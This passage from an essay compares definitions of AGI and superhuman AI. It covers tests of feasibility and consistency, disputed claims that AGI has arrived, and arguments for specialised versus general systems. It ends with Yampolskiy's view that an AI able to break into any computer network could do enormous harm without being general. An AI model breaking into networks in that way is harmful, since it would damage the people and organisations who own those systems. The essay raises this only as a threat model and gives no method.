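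Taken literally, SAI fails the feasibility test, because an SAI must be able to exceed humans at *any* task they can do. A careful person never loses at noughts and crosses, and no machine can do better. Changing "exceed" to "match or exceed" would fix this. SAI easily meets the consistency test because Goldfeder and colleagues dropped the word "general".

Assessing whether a system is an SAI is harder. A household robot that already knows how to make a bed needs no time to learn it, so a measure based only on speed gives credit for stored skills. Chollet's formula avoids this by dividing by what the system knew at the start. Someone also has to choose which useful tasks to time and how much each should count. Otherwise, two researchers could test the same system on different tasks and disagree about whether it is an SAI.

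### If everyone agreed on the words

Much of this dispute is about how to define AGI. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. According to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, the physicist who coined the term also thinks AGI is here.

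Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* answers no, because current AI is superhuman at some mental tasks and worse than almost all humans at others. Chen and colleagues could accept most of that description and still answer yes, because they require an AI to do *almost* all of the tasks a human can do. The disagreement is therefore partly about how many failures "almost" allows. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes Chen and colleagues for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI", and suggests that the question of whether we already have AGI is the bigger problem.

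Hendrycks and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft have treated AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. They object that the iPhone has made billions without being intelligent. They propose separate names for other important kinds of AI, such as one that can do AI research without people and one that makes human labour obsolete, and note that some of these could arrive before AGI.

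If everyone replaced the word "general" with a list of tasks, a level of performance and a budget, Huang and Todd might have little to argue about. Other disagreements would remain, such as whether a model can keep learning over weeks on the job, as a new employee does. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this ability perhaps the most important thing that AI systems lack, and an experiment could settle whether any particular system has it.

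Another question is whether today's kind of language model can improve much further. Goldfeder and colleagues think it can't, because it writes one piece of text at a time and its errors build up. But a model that notices its mistakes can fix them. How often models do this has to be found by studying them, because it doesn't depend on how intelligence is defined.

Goldfeder and colleagues also disagree with others about what to build. They want specialised systems, with one AI to fold proteins and another to fold laundry. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, supports their view. The history of AlphaGo is evidence for a more general approach, since a method designed for Go went on to beat programs designed for chess. Both views could be right, because one general learning method can produce many specialised systems.

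The meaning of "general" may matter less to disagreements about how dangerous AI is than people assume. Yampolskiy, who has one of the strictest definitions of AGI, thinks an AI would need to surpass humans in only a few strategic areas to be dangerous. For example, an AI that could break into any computer network might do enormous harm even if it couldn't make a cup of coffee.
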